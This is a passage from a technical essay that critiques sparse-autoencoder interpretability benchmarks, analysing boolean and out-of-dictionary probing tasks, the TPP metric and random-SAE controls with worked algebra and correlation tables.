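In the third row, a or b alone gives 1, which is below the threshold. Together they give 2, which is above it, and c alone also gives 2 because it has double weight. Rules that join three features with only AND or only OR work the same way, with thresholds of 2.5 and 0.5 respectively.

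Every AND/OR combination of two or three features has such a rule, but some combinations of four do not. For (a AND b) OR (c AND d), the weights of a and b must together exceed the threshold, and so must those of c and d, so all four weights must add up to more than twice the threshold. But the weights of a and c must together stay at or below the threshold, and so must those of b and d, so the four weights can't add up to more than twice the threshold. By stopping at three features, Chanin made sure that a perfect dictionary could in principle solve every in-dictionary task.

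XOR, which means "exactly one of the two", already fails with two features. With weights $w_a$ and $w_b$ and a threshold $t$, the rule would need all of these to hold:

$$w_a > t, \qquad w_b > t, \qquad 0 \le t, \qquad w_a + w_b \le t$$

The first two conditions give $w_a + w_b > 2t$. Since $t$ isn't negative, $2t \ge t$, so $w_a + w_b > t$, which contradicts the last condition. The audit has no XOR tasks. But XOR and OR are the same label when two features can never fire together. A character is never both a capital and a lowercase L, so a probe can detect "exactly one of them" as easily as "either of them".

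Real latents fire at varying strengths, which affects AND more than OR. A threshold on the sum of the latent values can detect an OR if it is just above zero, but it can detect an AND perfectly only if the weakest pair of firings adds up to more than the strongest single firing. If strengths range from 3 to 5, any pair adds up to at least 6, so a threshold of 5.5 works. If they range from 2 to 6, a weak pair can add up to only 4 while a single firing can reach 6, so no threshold separates every case. In general, the strongest firing must be less than twice the weakest for an AND of two features, and less than 1.5 times the weakest for an AND of three.

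AND concepts should be harder still in the language-model benchmark, which averages each latent over up to 128 tokens. A feature that fires on one token has a very different average from one that fires on fifty. Averaging also hides whether two features fired on the same token or at opposite ends of the text. It affects OR concepts much less, because they only require one of the features to fire somewhere in the text.

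By the same algebra, a dense probe can detect an OR of several features as well as it can detect a single feature. Mueller and colleagues found that each dense probe detected its own concept almost perfectly and was at chance on the others, but this doesn't show that the model has one feature for each concept.

### What a perfect dictionary would score

Even with a perfect dictionary, a probe loses accuracy when $k$ is smaller than the number of features in the label. Suppose a and b fire independently, each on 10 percent of activations. Then "a OR b" is true for 19 percent of activations, and a fires on 10 of those 19. A probe that uses only the latent for a detects 10/19 = 0.526 of the positives and rejects every negative, so its balanced accuracy is (0.526 + 1)/2 = 0.763.

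For "a AND b" the same probe detects every positive. Its mistakes are the activations with a but not b, which make up 9 percent of the total and 0.091 of the negatives. Its accuracy is (1 + 0.909)/2 = 0.955. The table extends this to other labels, with c also firing 10 percent of the time:

| Label | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a OR b | 0.763 | 1 | 1 |
| a AND b | 0.955 | 1 | 1 |
| (a AND b) OR c | 0.959 | 0.959 | 1 |
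| a XOR b | 0.744 | 0.994 | 0.994 |

In the third row, adding a second latent doesn't help at all, because the latent for c already detects 92 percent of the positives and the latents for a and b are useful only together.

A linear probe can't compute XOR, and the probe that scores 0.994 on it is detecting OR instead. OR gives the wrong answer only when both features fire, which happens in 1 percent of activations, while negatives make up 82 percent. If each feature fired half the time, the four combinations would be equally common and the probe could get at most three of them right, for an accuracy of at most 0.75. When features are rare, a very high accuracy therefore doesn't show that the probe has represented the combination correctly.

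AND tasks have a similar weakness. Suppose 10 percent of the people in a dataset play soccer, half are female and half are alive, all independently. A latent for soccer then detects living female soccer players with a balanced accuracy of 0.962, although three-quarters of the people it selects are either male or dead. Its F1 on the original, unbalanced dataset is 0.4.

The choice of negatives explains the difference. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 compound words such as "prime factors", they used negatives that shared one of the two words, so a neuron for "prime" alone would not pass. Chanin's tasks draw their negatives from the general pool, where most activations contain neither feature. If half the negatives in the "a AND b" task instead contained only a and the other half only b, the best single latent's score would fall from 0.955 to 0.75, while two latents together would still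 score perfectly.

At small $k$, a faulty dictionary can outscore a perfect one on boolean tasks. If an SAE has merged a and b into one latent that fires on either of them, that latent scores 1 on "a OR b", while the perfect dictionary scores 0.763. Likewise, a latent that fires only when both are present scores 1 on "a AND b". This should seldom matter in the audit, since an SAE is unlikely to merge two features that Chanin drew at random. It matters more for human concepts, whose parts tend to be related.

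### How well boolean tasks rank the SAEs

Chanin reports these correlations between top-k accuracy and ground-truth quality:

| Tasks | Quality measure | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean, in-dictionary | GT-MCC | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| Boolean, mixed | GT-MCC | +0.55 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Boolean, in-dictionary | GT-F1 | +0.47 | +0.37 | +0.51 |
| Boolean, mixed | GT-F1 | +0.52 | +0.45 | +0.46 |

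At $k$ = 16, boolean tasks rank the SAEs much more accurately than single-feature tasks, whose correlation with GT-MCC was +0.49. At $k$ = 1, boolean tasks are less accurate than single-feature tasks, whose correlation was +0.70. Chanin's conclusion that sparse probing is reasonably well calibrated relies heavily on the boolean results at $k$ = 16, but the language-model benchmark uses a smaller $k$, where the boolean evidence is weaker.

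The correlations with GT-F1 help rule out the possibility that boolean accuracy and GT-MCC agree only because both rise with L0. GT-F1 mostly falls as L0 rises, so a score that only followed L0 should correlate positively with GT-MCC and negatively with GT-F1. Single-feature tasks showed this pattern at $k$ = 16 (+0.49 and −0.22), but boolean accuracy correlates positively with both. It probably reflects differences between architectures that affect the directions and the firing together.

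The correlation with GT-MCC rises with $k$ in both boolean categories. Chanin doesn't explain why, and the explanations below are inferences from how the tasks work.

Part of the rise may come from the change of panel, from 15 SAEs to 35 at $k$ = 16. If the SAEs were independent, a correlation of +0.48 among 15 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.05 to +0.80, and +0.87 among 35 with one from about +0.75 to +0.93. The rise from $k$ = 4 to $k$ = 16 could easily be chance. However, the correlation for single-feature tasks fell from +0.76 to +0.49 with the same change of panel, so the larger panel doesn't raise every correlation.

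The way the benchmark selects latents could also hold the score back at small $k$. Mean difference ranks latents one at a time, and a feature's ancestors in the hierarchy always fire with it. Take "a OR b", where a and b come from different trees and each fires on 0.6 percent of activations. Suppose their parents fire on 2.4 percent and the roots of their trees on 10 percent. With perfect latents of equal strength, the mean differences are:

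| Latent | Share of positives where it fires | Share of negatives where it fires | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Parent of a | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Root of a's tree | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

The latents for b, its parent and its root have almost the same values. The latent for a's parent is close enough behind that a slightly unusual sample, or slightly higher strengths, could rank it above b. A 2-sparse probe would then use a and its parent, miss the positives that contain only b, and score about 0.75 instead of 1. If b is rarer than a, all three latents from a's tree can rank above it. These errors are weak evidence of the dictionary's quality, and they should mostly disappear at $k$ = 16, when the probe has room for every relative of three features.

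The third likely factor is saturation. Single-feature tasks saturate at $k$ = 16, but a probe for a three-feature label has to divide its 16 latents among the features, which leaves about five for each. This makes it similar to a single-feature probe with $k$ = 4 or 5, and single-feature tasks gave their best correlation at $k$ = 4.

Boolean labels can also magnify small faults. The table assumes that the probe has one latent for each feature, and that a and b again fire 10 percent of the time:

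| Fault in each latent | Single feature | a OR b | a AND b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 5 percent of its feature's firings | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.951 |
| Also fires, just as strongly, on 1 percent of other activations | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.999 |

Combining two latents with AND nearly doubles the error from missed positives, because either latent can miss one, while combining them with OR doubles the error from false alarms, because either can cause one. A suite with both tasks is sensitive to both kinds of error, which might explain why its scores also correlate with GT-F1.

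Two checks would help separate these explanations. Running all 35 SAEs at every value of $k$ would keep the panel the same throughout, and giving each probe exactly the latents that best match the features in its label would remove the selection problem. Repeating the boolean tasks on the variants of the synthetic model would also help, since Chanin's sparse probing results on those variants cover only single features. The variant in which strengths vary 2.5 times as much would be especially informative, because strength is what makes AND difficult.

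### Mixed tasks are mostly in-dictionary tasks

Mixed tasks pair in-dictionary with out-of-dictionary features, imitating a realistic situation in which an SAE's dictionary covers only part of a concept. When Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs for GPT-2 small, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger one had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smaller. One of those 657 fired on the phrase "make sure". On text where it fired, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. The smaller SAE had evidently missed something, so its dictionary would only partly cover any human concept that included this feature.

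In the audit, the accuracy on mixed tasks ranks the SAEs almost as well as the accuracy on boolean in-dictionary tasks. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a probe can often solve a mixed task with the in-dictionary feature alone. Let that feature fire with probability $p$ and the missing one with probability $q$, independently. A perfect latent for the in-dictionary feature then has a balanced accuracy of

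$$\text{OR: } \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{p}{p + q - pq}\right), \qquad \text{AND: } 1 - \frac{p(1-q)}{2(1-pq)}$$

| In-dictionary feature fires | Missing feature fires | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 0.982 | 0.975 |
| 0.6% | 0.07% | 0.948 | 0.997 |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.750 | 0.999 |

The second row uses the average rates for the two groups of features in the synthetic model. In the first row, an SAE that had also learned the missing feature could gain only about two percentage points. The missing feature matters much in an OR only when it is about as common as the other feature, as in the third row.

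Such balanced cases are unlikely, because an OR must be true about 3.4 percent of the time to provide the required number of positive examples. If the missing feature fires 0.2 percent of the time, the other feature must account for at least 94 percent of the positives, so it scores at least 0.97 alone. ANDs of unrelated features are usually too rare to provide enough positives.

An AND would be more common if the two features were related, but the AND and the OR would then each reduce to a single feature. If the missing feature is a descendant of the one in the dictionary, it fires only when its ancestor does. "Both are firing" then means the same as "the descendant is firing", and "either is firing" means the same as "the ancestor is firing".

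The mixed results therefore show that adding a small unknown part to a label doesn't spoil the ranking. They provide little evidence about whether a probe can compensate for a feature that the SAE lacks, or whether the benchmark can distinguish an SAE that has learned the missing feature from one that hasn't.

### Random combinations and human concepts

The boolean tasks imitate the logical form of a human concept but not its content. Nobody would name the combination "features 12 and 123, or feature 1,037", because people group features that have something in common. This difference could change the results in several ways.

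Related features may have similar directions, whereas the synthetic ones are close to perpendicular. A latent pointing halfway between two features responds to each at 87 percent of full strength if they are 60 degrees apart, but at 71 percent if they are perpendicular. A coarse latent can therefore detect an OR of related features more strongly, and an SAE is more likely to learn one. On language models, top-1 accuracy may favour coarse dictionaries to a degree that can't be measured with random combinations.

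Human concepts may also have many more than three parts. Suppose a concept is an OR of $m$ equally common features that never fire together, and the dictionary has a perfect latent for each. A k-sparse probe then has an accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{k}{m}\right) \quad \text{for } k \le m$$

With ten parts, this gives 0.55 at $k$ = 1, 0.6 at $k$ = 2 and 0.75 at $k$ = 5. Even a perfect dictionary would look poor at every $k$ that the language-model benchmark reports by default. If sentiment in real text resembles sentiment in Mueller and colleagues' grammar, where about ten latents were useful, the sentiment score depends more on how many parts sentiment has than on how accurately the SAE represents them.

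The biggest difficulty is that a compound concept and a faulty SAE can produce identical scores. Suppose three-quarters of the L's in a test set are lowercase, and the model has separate features for the two forms. With perfect latents, accuracy is 0.875 at $k$ = 1 and 1 at $k$ = 2. An SAE gets the same two scores if the model has a single feature for L but absorption splits the L's between two latents in the same proportions. Checking which latents fire together doesn't distinguish the two cases, since in both only one of the two latents fires on each L.

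On synthetic data, a researcher knows which case applies and can compare each score with the perfect oracle's score on the same task. On a language model, the nearest substitute is to probe for the same concept with several dictionaries. If the probe needs ten latents from one dictionary and two from another, the concept alone can't explain the difference. But the dictionary that needs only two isn't necessarily better, because it may have merged features that the model represents separately, as the SAE with a latent for blue squares did.

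## What should happen on features outside the dictionary?

A high score on a feature that the SAE should have learned means little if an SAE without the feature would have scored just as high. The out-of-dictionary tasks check for this by running the same probing procedure on features that Chanin assumes the SAEs lack. If the SAEs score high on these features too, something is wrong with the test.

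### Control tasks in earlier probing research

Researchers needed a control of this kind before SAEs existed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from a model's activations. Such a probe might read the part of speech from the activation, or it might only identify the word and output the tag that word usually had in the training examples.

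To tell these apart, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45. If "dog" draws the tag for adverbs, every "dog" in every sentence counts as an adverb. Nothing about grammar helps with this task, so a probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag. They then defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

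*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, describes the method as assigning random labels to inputs. But each word needs one random label that stays the same across examples. If each occurrence of "dog" had its own random label, no probe could beat chance on new sentences, so the control would never flag any probe.

These are the results for ELMo, an early language model, in percent:

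| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One large hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One small hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are nearly equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a large hidden layer can memorise almost any assignment of tags, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer barely reduces accuracy and makes memorising much harder. Limiting a sparse probe to $k$ latents restricts it in a similar way.

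The control also changed a comparison between layers, which is closer to the purpose of an SAE benchmark. A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's lead may only mean that words are easier to identify there. An untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings scored 96.3, nearly as high as the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

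*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that these control tasks remove the ambiguity of real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and the activations may contain information that helps predict even made-up labels.

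This problem is more serious in the audit, because its out-of-dictionary features are real. They contribute to the activation, and the SAE's encoder receives the whole activation, so a feature missing from the dictionary can still affect the latents.

### A low score and an unrelated score

Chanin gives two criteria for these tasks. When he introduces them, he writes that something has gone wrong if a benchmark scores highly on a feature that the SAE is not explicitly tracking. When he presents the results, he requires that the score should not correlate with the SAE's quality. A benchmark can meet either criterion and fail the other, as in this example with four SAEs:

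| | SAE with worst GT-MCC | Second worst | Second best | Best | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Benchmark 2 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | +1 |

Benchmark 1 gives every SAE a high score for a feature that none of them has, and the better SAEs don't score higher than the others. Benchmark 2 gives low scores, but they rank the SAEs perfectly.

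The correlation matters more for comparing SAEs, since adding the same amount to every score changes no ranking, while the level of the scores matters more for judging whether an accuracy of 0.95 means that an SAE has a latent for French. Chanin's correlations are evidence only about the ranking. He shows the accuracies only in scatter plots, not as numbers, so the audit gives no figure for how high an SAE can score on a feature it lacks.

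### What the correlations show

| Out-of-dictionary tasks | Quality measure | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | GT-MCC | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| Boolean | GT-MCC | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |
| Single | GT-F1 | −0.35 | −0.58 | −0.37 |
| Boolean | GT-F1 | −0.25 | −0.53 | −0.53 |

All six correlations with GT-MCC fall within the range expected by chance (±0.52 for the 15 SAEs at $k$ = 1 and 4, ±0.33 for the 35 at $k$ = 16), so the benchmark passes the control on this measure.

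The pass is more convincing for boolean tasks than for single-feature tasks. At $k$ = 16, the correlation between boolean-task scores and GT-MCC is +0.87 inside the dictionary and −0.22 outside it, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. For single-feature tasks, the correlations are +0.49 and +0.19. Even if the true correlations were equal, two independent samples of 35 SAEs would differ by that much about one time in six.

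A test too noisy to detect anything would also produce a correlation near zero. At the average firing rate, an out-of-dictionary feature provides about 44 positive examples to split between training and testing. Depending on how the task generator splits them, the test set might contain between 9 and 33 positives and as many negatives. The accuracy on one task then has a standard error of about 6 to 12 percentage points. If the 92 tasks are divided evenly among the five categories, averaging over the roughly 18 in each reduces this to between 1.4 and 2.7 points. All the SAEs are tested on the same examples, so they share some of the error, but a real difference of one point between two SAEs could easily go unnoticed.

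A positive control would show whether the tasks can detect anything. Chanin's perfect oracle has latents for the first 4,096 of the 16,384 features. A larger oracle with latents for all of them should score close to 100 percent on the out-of-dictionary tasks. If it didn't, the near-zero correlations would be weak evidence about the benchmark.

#### Does a negative correlation count as a pass?

All six correlations with GT-F1 are negative, and four are outside the chance range, though two of those four only barely. SAEs whose latents fire less accurately tend to score higher on features that they lack. Chanin doesn't discuss this. Taken literally, his criterion is not met, because the score correlates with quality. But one could argue that the control should only detect benchmarks that give better SAEs credit for features they lack, in which case only a positive correlation would count as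 a failure.

The literal reading is safer, because there is a plausible way for inaccurate firing to raise the score. Suppose an absent feature fires with strength 4, and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.15 with the template of some latent. It adds 0.6 to that latent's input. The other features already cause interference with a typical size of about 1, so the addition is too small to notice reliably, but it changes how often the latent fires:

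| The latent fires when its input exceeds | Fires when the absent feature is present | Fires otherwise | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 2% | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 31% | 0.62 |

The latent with the lower threshold produces many more false positives for its own feature, which lowers GT-F1. It also carries more information about the feature missing from the dictionary, and a probe can combine that information across 16 such latents. This explanation is an inference from how the encoder works, and Chanin's data don't test it directly. It is consistent with GT-F1 mostly falling as L0 rises.

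If it is right, the benchmark is biased on language models. Some of the concepts in its tasks will have no latent in any of the SAEs, and on those concepts the score will favour SAEs that fire too much. This might partly explain why ReLU SAEs with hundreds of active latents did so well on Gemma-2-2B.

One possible correction, based on the idea of selectivity, is to subtract each SAE's average accuracy on out-of-dictionary tasks from its average on in-dictionary tasks. At $k$ = 16 nearly every trained SAE scores above 0.99 on single in-dictionary features, so the difference would depend mostly on out-of-dictionary accuracy, and SAEs with many false alarms would have more subtracted. The corrected score might therefore track GT-F1 better than the original score, which has a correlation of −0.22 with GT-F1. Chanin doesn't report a corrected score, but he has the accuracies needed to calculate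 it.

### How a missing feature can still be detectable

A probe can detect some missing features almost perfectly without relying on overlapping directions. Of the 12,288 out-of-dictionary features, 6,784 (55 percent) are great-grandchildren with a parent that the SAE should have learned.

A child fires only when its parent does, so a perfect latent for the parent detects every occurrence of the child. Its only mistakes are the activations that contain the parent without this child. If the parent fires with probability $p$ and the child with probability $c$, the balanced accuracy is

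$$1 - \frac{p - c}{2(1 - c)}$$

For a parent that fires on 1 percent of activations and a child that fires on 0.25 percent, this gives 99.6 percent. These rates are realistic because a parent's four children are mutually exclusive, so on average each can fire on at most a quarter of the parent's activations.

In this example the SAE has no latent for the child, yet detection on the benchmark is near-perfect. The parent's latent has an F1 of only 0.4 for the child on the original mixture, but it does well on the benchmark because few of the random negatives contain the parent. Even if the SAE also had no latent for the parent, a latent for a grandparent that fires on 4 percent of activations would score 98.1 percent.

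The remaining 5,504 features belong to no tree, but in-dictionary features can still carry a little information about them because the program makes the firing of features weakly correlated. Suppose one of the 5,504 fires on 0.1 percent of activations, and the score that determines whether it fires has a correlation of 0.1 with the corresponding score of an in-dictionary feature. If the in-dictionary feature fires on 10 percent of activations overall, it fires on about 17 percent of those where the other feature is present.

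| Missing feature | What the probe uses | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Great-grandchild | Latent for the parent | 0.996 |
| Great-grandchild, with the parent present in all negatives | Latent for the parent | 0.50 |
| Outside any tree | One latent for a correlated feature | 0.54 |
| Outside any tree | 16 latents like this, firing independently | 0.66 |

The second row shows how to close the larger leak. If every negative example contains the parent, the parent's latent can't separate the classes and its accuracy falls to chance. The last row suggests that even on a flawless benchmark, accuracy on a missing feature wouldn't be exactly 0.5. An accuracy of 0.6 at $k$ = 16 isn't necessarily a problem, but 0.99 would mean that the tasks don't work as a control.

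How much of this affects the audit depends on which features its tasks draw, and the paper doesn't list them. Its examples of out-of-dictionary probing tasks use features 12,340, 12,492 and 15,873, which have no parent because they lie beyond 10,880. Three features drawn at random from the out-of-dictionary range would all be parentless only 9 percent of the time. This hints that Chanin avoided the trees on purpose, but he may have picked the examples only as illustrations.

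The correlations suggest that most of the tasks involve parentless features. If many tasks involved great-grandchildren, the probe would in effect be detecting their parents, and the results should resemble those for in-dictionary features. But at $k$ = 1 the correlation with GT-MCC is +0.70 for in-dictionary features and +0.01 for out-of-dictionary ones. The average accuracy would be a more direct check. At $k$ = 1, a perfect dictionary should score about 0.79 if the tasks cover all the out-of-dictionary features evenly, and not much above 0.5 if they cover only parentless ones.

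### A metric that fails the control

The same kind of control exposed a problem with another SAEBench metric, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP). TPP tests whether an SAE separates related concepts well enough for a researcher to remove one and leave the others alone. On language models, the concepts are groups of four professions. For each profession in turn, the program does the following:

1. It trains four yes-or-no probes on the latents, one for each profession.
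2. It finds the $N$ latents whose removal most damages the probe for the chosen profession, and sets them to zero.
3. It subtracts the average loss of accuracy in the other three probes from the loss in the chosen one.

If the probe for nurses drops from 0.95 to 0.75 and the other three lose 0.02 on average, the score is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18. The usual setting is $N$ = 10.

In the synthetic version, four sibling features replace the four professions. Chanin used 60 groups of great-grandchildren, 30 of them inside the dictionary and 30 outside. The correlations with GT-MCC came out the wrong way round:

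| Groups | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-dictionary | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| Out-of-dictionary | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

At the usual setting, TPP tracks the quality of the directions for features that the SAE should lack, but not for features that it should have. The out-of-dictionary correlation is larger than the in-dictionary one at every $N$. GT-F1 doesn't support the metric either, because its correlation with the in-dictionary score at $N$ = 10 is −0.69.

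The parents can't explain this result as they could for probing. In each group, every example is an activation in which one of the four siblings fires, so the siblings' shared parent always fires too, and its latent doesn't help tell them apart. Chanin suspects that TPP measures some kind of mixing between in-dictionary and out-of-dictionary features. For example, a latent for some other feature might contain part of one sibling's direction, and setting it to zero would then damage that sibling's probe more than the others. This is possible but doesn't explain why SAEs with more accurate directions would show more mixing.

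TPP also did badly in Chanin's experiments on language models. With the Gemma Scope SAE of 65,000 latents and $N$ = 10, the average score was 0.025. The smallest detectable difference between two single runs was 0.039, so a typical SAE could not be distinguished from one that scored zero. For $N$ of 50 or more, the score fell during training for all four of his very different SAEs. He recommends that researchers stop using the metric.

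Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on TPP, but a TPP score is poor evidence that they are better SAEs. They may well be better, since they also have the best GT-MCC and GT-F1 on the standard synthetic model.

### Changing how often and how strongly features fire

Chanin repeated the out-of-dictionary tasks on the three variants of the synthetic model. The table shows correlations with GT-MCC at $k$ = 16 for sparse probing and $N$ = 10 for TPP. Each variant's correlations come from nine SAEs: five trained SAEs, the perfect oracle and the three damaged SAEs. The main results exclude the oracle and the damaged SAEs.

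| Model | Probing, in-dictionary | Probing, out-of-dictionary | TPP, in-dictionary | TPP, out-of-dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.58 | +0.23 | +0.18 | +0.38 |
| Features fire half as often | +0.68 | +0.13 | +0.65 | +0.17 |
| Features fire 1.5 times as often | +1.00 | +0.73 | +0.77 | +0.18 |
| Strengths vary 2.5 times as much | +0.98 | +0.67 | +0.75 | −0.03 |

(The probing columns cover single features only.)

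Sparse probing seems to fail the control on two of the variants, though it passed on the standard model. Chanin attributes this to missing features that fire often enough for a probe to detect them through correlated latents that the SAE does have. He concludes that the benchmark's insensitivity to missing features depends on the standard model's firing rates and isn't guaranteed elsewhere.

This explanation fits only one of the two variants. Chanin describes both as having higher firing rates, but the variant with a correlation of +0.67 changes how much the strengths vary, not the firing rates. If anything, its features fire slightly less often, because a wider spread produces more negative strengths, which the program sets to zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a wider spread made directions easier to learn but individual firings harder to detect. It is unclear how this would help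 a probe find missing features.

The choice of SAEs probably accounts for part of both results. Two of the damaged SAEs have random weights. If these two come last on both accuracy and GT-MCC, and the other seven are in random order, the expected correlation is about +0.53. With nine independent SAEs, a correlation has to reach 0.70 to differ significantly from zero, so +0.67 is not significant.

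The oracle's results suggest that the leak comes from features that fire together, either as parent and child or through the weaker correlations. Its encoder returns the exact strengths of the in-dictionary features and nothing else, so overlapping directions can't help it detect a missing feature. The oracle ranks first on GT-MCC. If it had come last on accuracy, the correlation between the two measures across the nine SAEs could not have exceeded +0.40. The actual correlations were +0.67 and +0.73, so it must have ranked sixth or better on accuracy in both variants, though noise could also have raised its rank.

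On TPP, the five trained SAEs still show the fault that Chanin found on the standard model. Their out-of-dictionary correlations are +0.60 when features fire half as often, +1.00 when they fire 1.5 times as often, and +0.90 when strengths vary more. With the oracle included, TPP appears to pass the control on all three variants, with higher correlations inside the dictionary than outside. The oracle probably explains much of this difference, because it has no latents for the missing siblings and should score near zero on TPP, despite being first on GT-MCC. Adding one such SAE at the bottom of five perfectly ranked ones lowers the correlation from +1.00 to +0.14. With so few SAEs, none of these values is precise.

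### Which features each SAE really lacks

All of these results depend on Chanin's assumption about which features the SAEs learned, and he didn't check that assumption for each SAE. The boundary at 4,096 is somewhat arbitrary, since feature 4,100 fires almost as often as feature 4,090. If an SAE learned feature 4,100, a high score on it would be correct, but the audit would count that score as a fault.

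Hedging also means that a feature can be partly in a dictionary. For instance, a parent feature's latent may contain some of each missing child's direction. The SAE has then partly learned the children, so when a probe finds traces of them, those traces really are in the dictionary.

Because the true features are known, one could easily replace the assumption with a measurement. For each SAE and task, this would mean recording the highest cosine similarity between the target feature and any latent's direction, and the best F1 any single latent achieves on that feature. A feature would count as missing from an SAE only if its highest cosine similarity were no greater than is usual for unrelated directions, about 0.15, and no latent detected it well. The correlations could then use only features missing from every SAE.

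The measurement would be especially useful for TPP. Better SAEs might score higher on the out-of-dictionary groups because they have learned some of those siblings, and the correlation between TPP score and SAE quality on those groups would then be legitimate. This would not explain why TPP fails to track quality on the groups inside the dictionary.

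## Can a meaningless dictionary score well?

Another kind of control keeps the probing tasks the same and damages the SAE. If a dictionary with no learned structure scores nearly as high as a trained one, a high score is weak evidence that the trained one found real features.

### A shuffled decoder and a random encoder

Chanin damaged a Gemma Scope SAE in two ways. The original has 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 125, and its input is the activation after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For the first damaged version, he shuffled the decoder's directions among the latents. A latent that fires on French text still does, but it may now output the direction for Go code. For the second, he replaced the weights with random numbers and chose one firing threshold for all latents, which brought L0 back to 124.5.

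He evaluated each version three times with different seeds. Both probing scores use $k$ = 5:

| SAE | Default probing | sae-probes | Autointerp | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Autointerp tests whether a language model can use a written description of a latent to predict when the latent fires. RAVEL tests whether changing some latents alters one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without altering others.

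Shuffling the decoder has no effect on the first three scores because none of them uses the decoder. It wouldn't change GT-MCC either, which matches directions to features in any order. It would change reconstruction error and GT-F1, which measures whether each latent fires with the feature that its own direction resembles. A high probing score can therefore support the claim that a latent detects French, but not that adding its direction would make the model write French.

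The random SAE is a more serious test. If guessing scores 0.5, the trained SAE scores 0.358 above guessing on the default test, and the random SAE scores 0.244 above it, or 68 percent as much. On sae-probes the figure is 64 percent. Chanin says both tests pass because the random SAE scores well below the trained one. He also warns that someone who saw only the random SAE's score of 0.744 might mistake a random projection for a weak but meaningful SAE.

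These scores can be compared only with one another. To save computing time, Chanin ran the default test on one file each of biographies, product reviews and news articles. The sae-probes scores also differ from those elsewhere in the audit, where the same trained SAE scored 0.806 at $k$ = 5.

### Why random latents carry information

If two classes of text have different average activations, almost any encoder template will respond to them slightly differently, because a random direction is almost never exactly perpendicular to the difference between the averages.

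Let $\delta$ be the vector from one class average to the other, and suppose that activations within each class vary by the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. For a template $w$ of length 1, the separation between the classes, in standard deviations, is

$$s = \frac{|w^\top \delta|}{\sigma}$$

If the values are normally distributed and the threshold is halfway between the averages, the accuracy is $\Phi(s/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $s$ is typically 0.2 for a random template, the accuracy is 0.54. A dense probe can use the direction of $\delta$. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the separation along that direction is $0.2 \times \sqrt{2304} = 9.6$, and the probe makes almost no mistakes. A concept can therefore be very easy to read from the whole activation but barely readable from one random template.

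The benchmark doesn't use a typical template, however. It searches the dictionary for the latents that respond most differently to the two classes:

| Random templates to choose from | Accuracy of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 2,304 | 0.64 |
| 16,384 | 0.66 |
| 73,728 | 0.67 |

A probe on the best five of 16,384 would reach about 0.80, since nearly perpendicular templates contribute mostly separate evidence. This model ignores firing thresholds and assumes all concepts are equally difficult, so it can't predict the 0.744 exactly. It shows that scores in this range don't require learned features.

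Averaging over the tokens of a text helps random latents too. If the separation is 0.02 standard deviations on a single token, averaging over 100 independent tokens raises it to 0.2. Random latents should therefore do better on properties of a whole text, such as its language or topic, than on properties of one token.

### Lucky samples and false discoveries

The best random template scores well because its direction happens to suit the task, so it will score equally well on new texts. A latent can also look informative because the sampled texts happen to favor it, and that advantage disappears on new texts.

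Suppose none of 16,384 latents has any relation to the label. With $N$ training examples, half of them positive, the difference between a latent's two class averages has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{N}$ standard deviations. The largest of 16,384 such differences should be about 4.1 times that:

| Training examples | Largest apparent separation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
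| 100 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The language-model benchmark has 4,000 training examples per task and tests on separate ones, so chance correlations can't explain a random SAE's score. They are a bigger danger for a researcher who lists every latent that correlates with sentiment and then interprets the list. At the usual 5 percent significance level, about 1,600 latents from a dictionary of 32,768 would make the list even if none had anything to do with sentiment.

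To limit such errors, Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, adapted a statistical method called Model-X knockoffs. It aims to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false entries in the final list:

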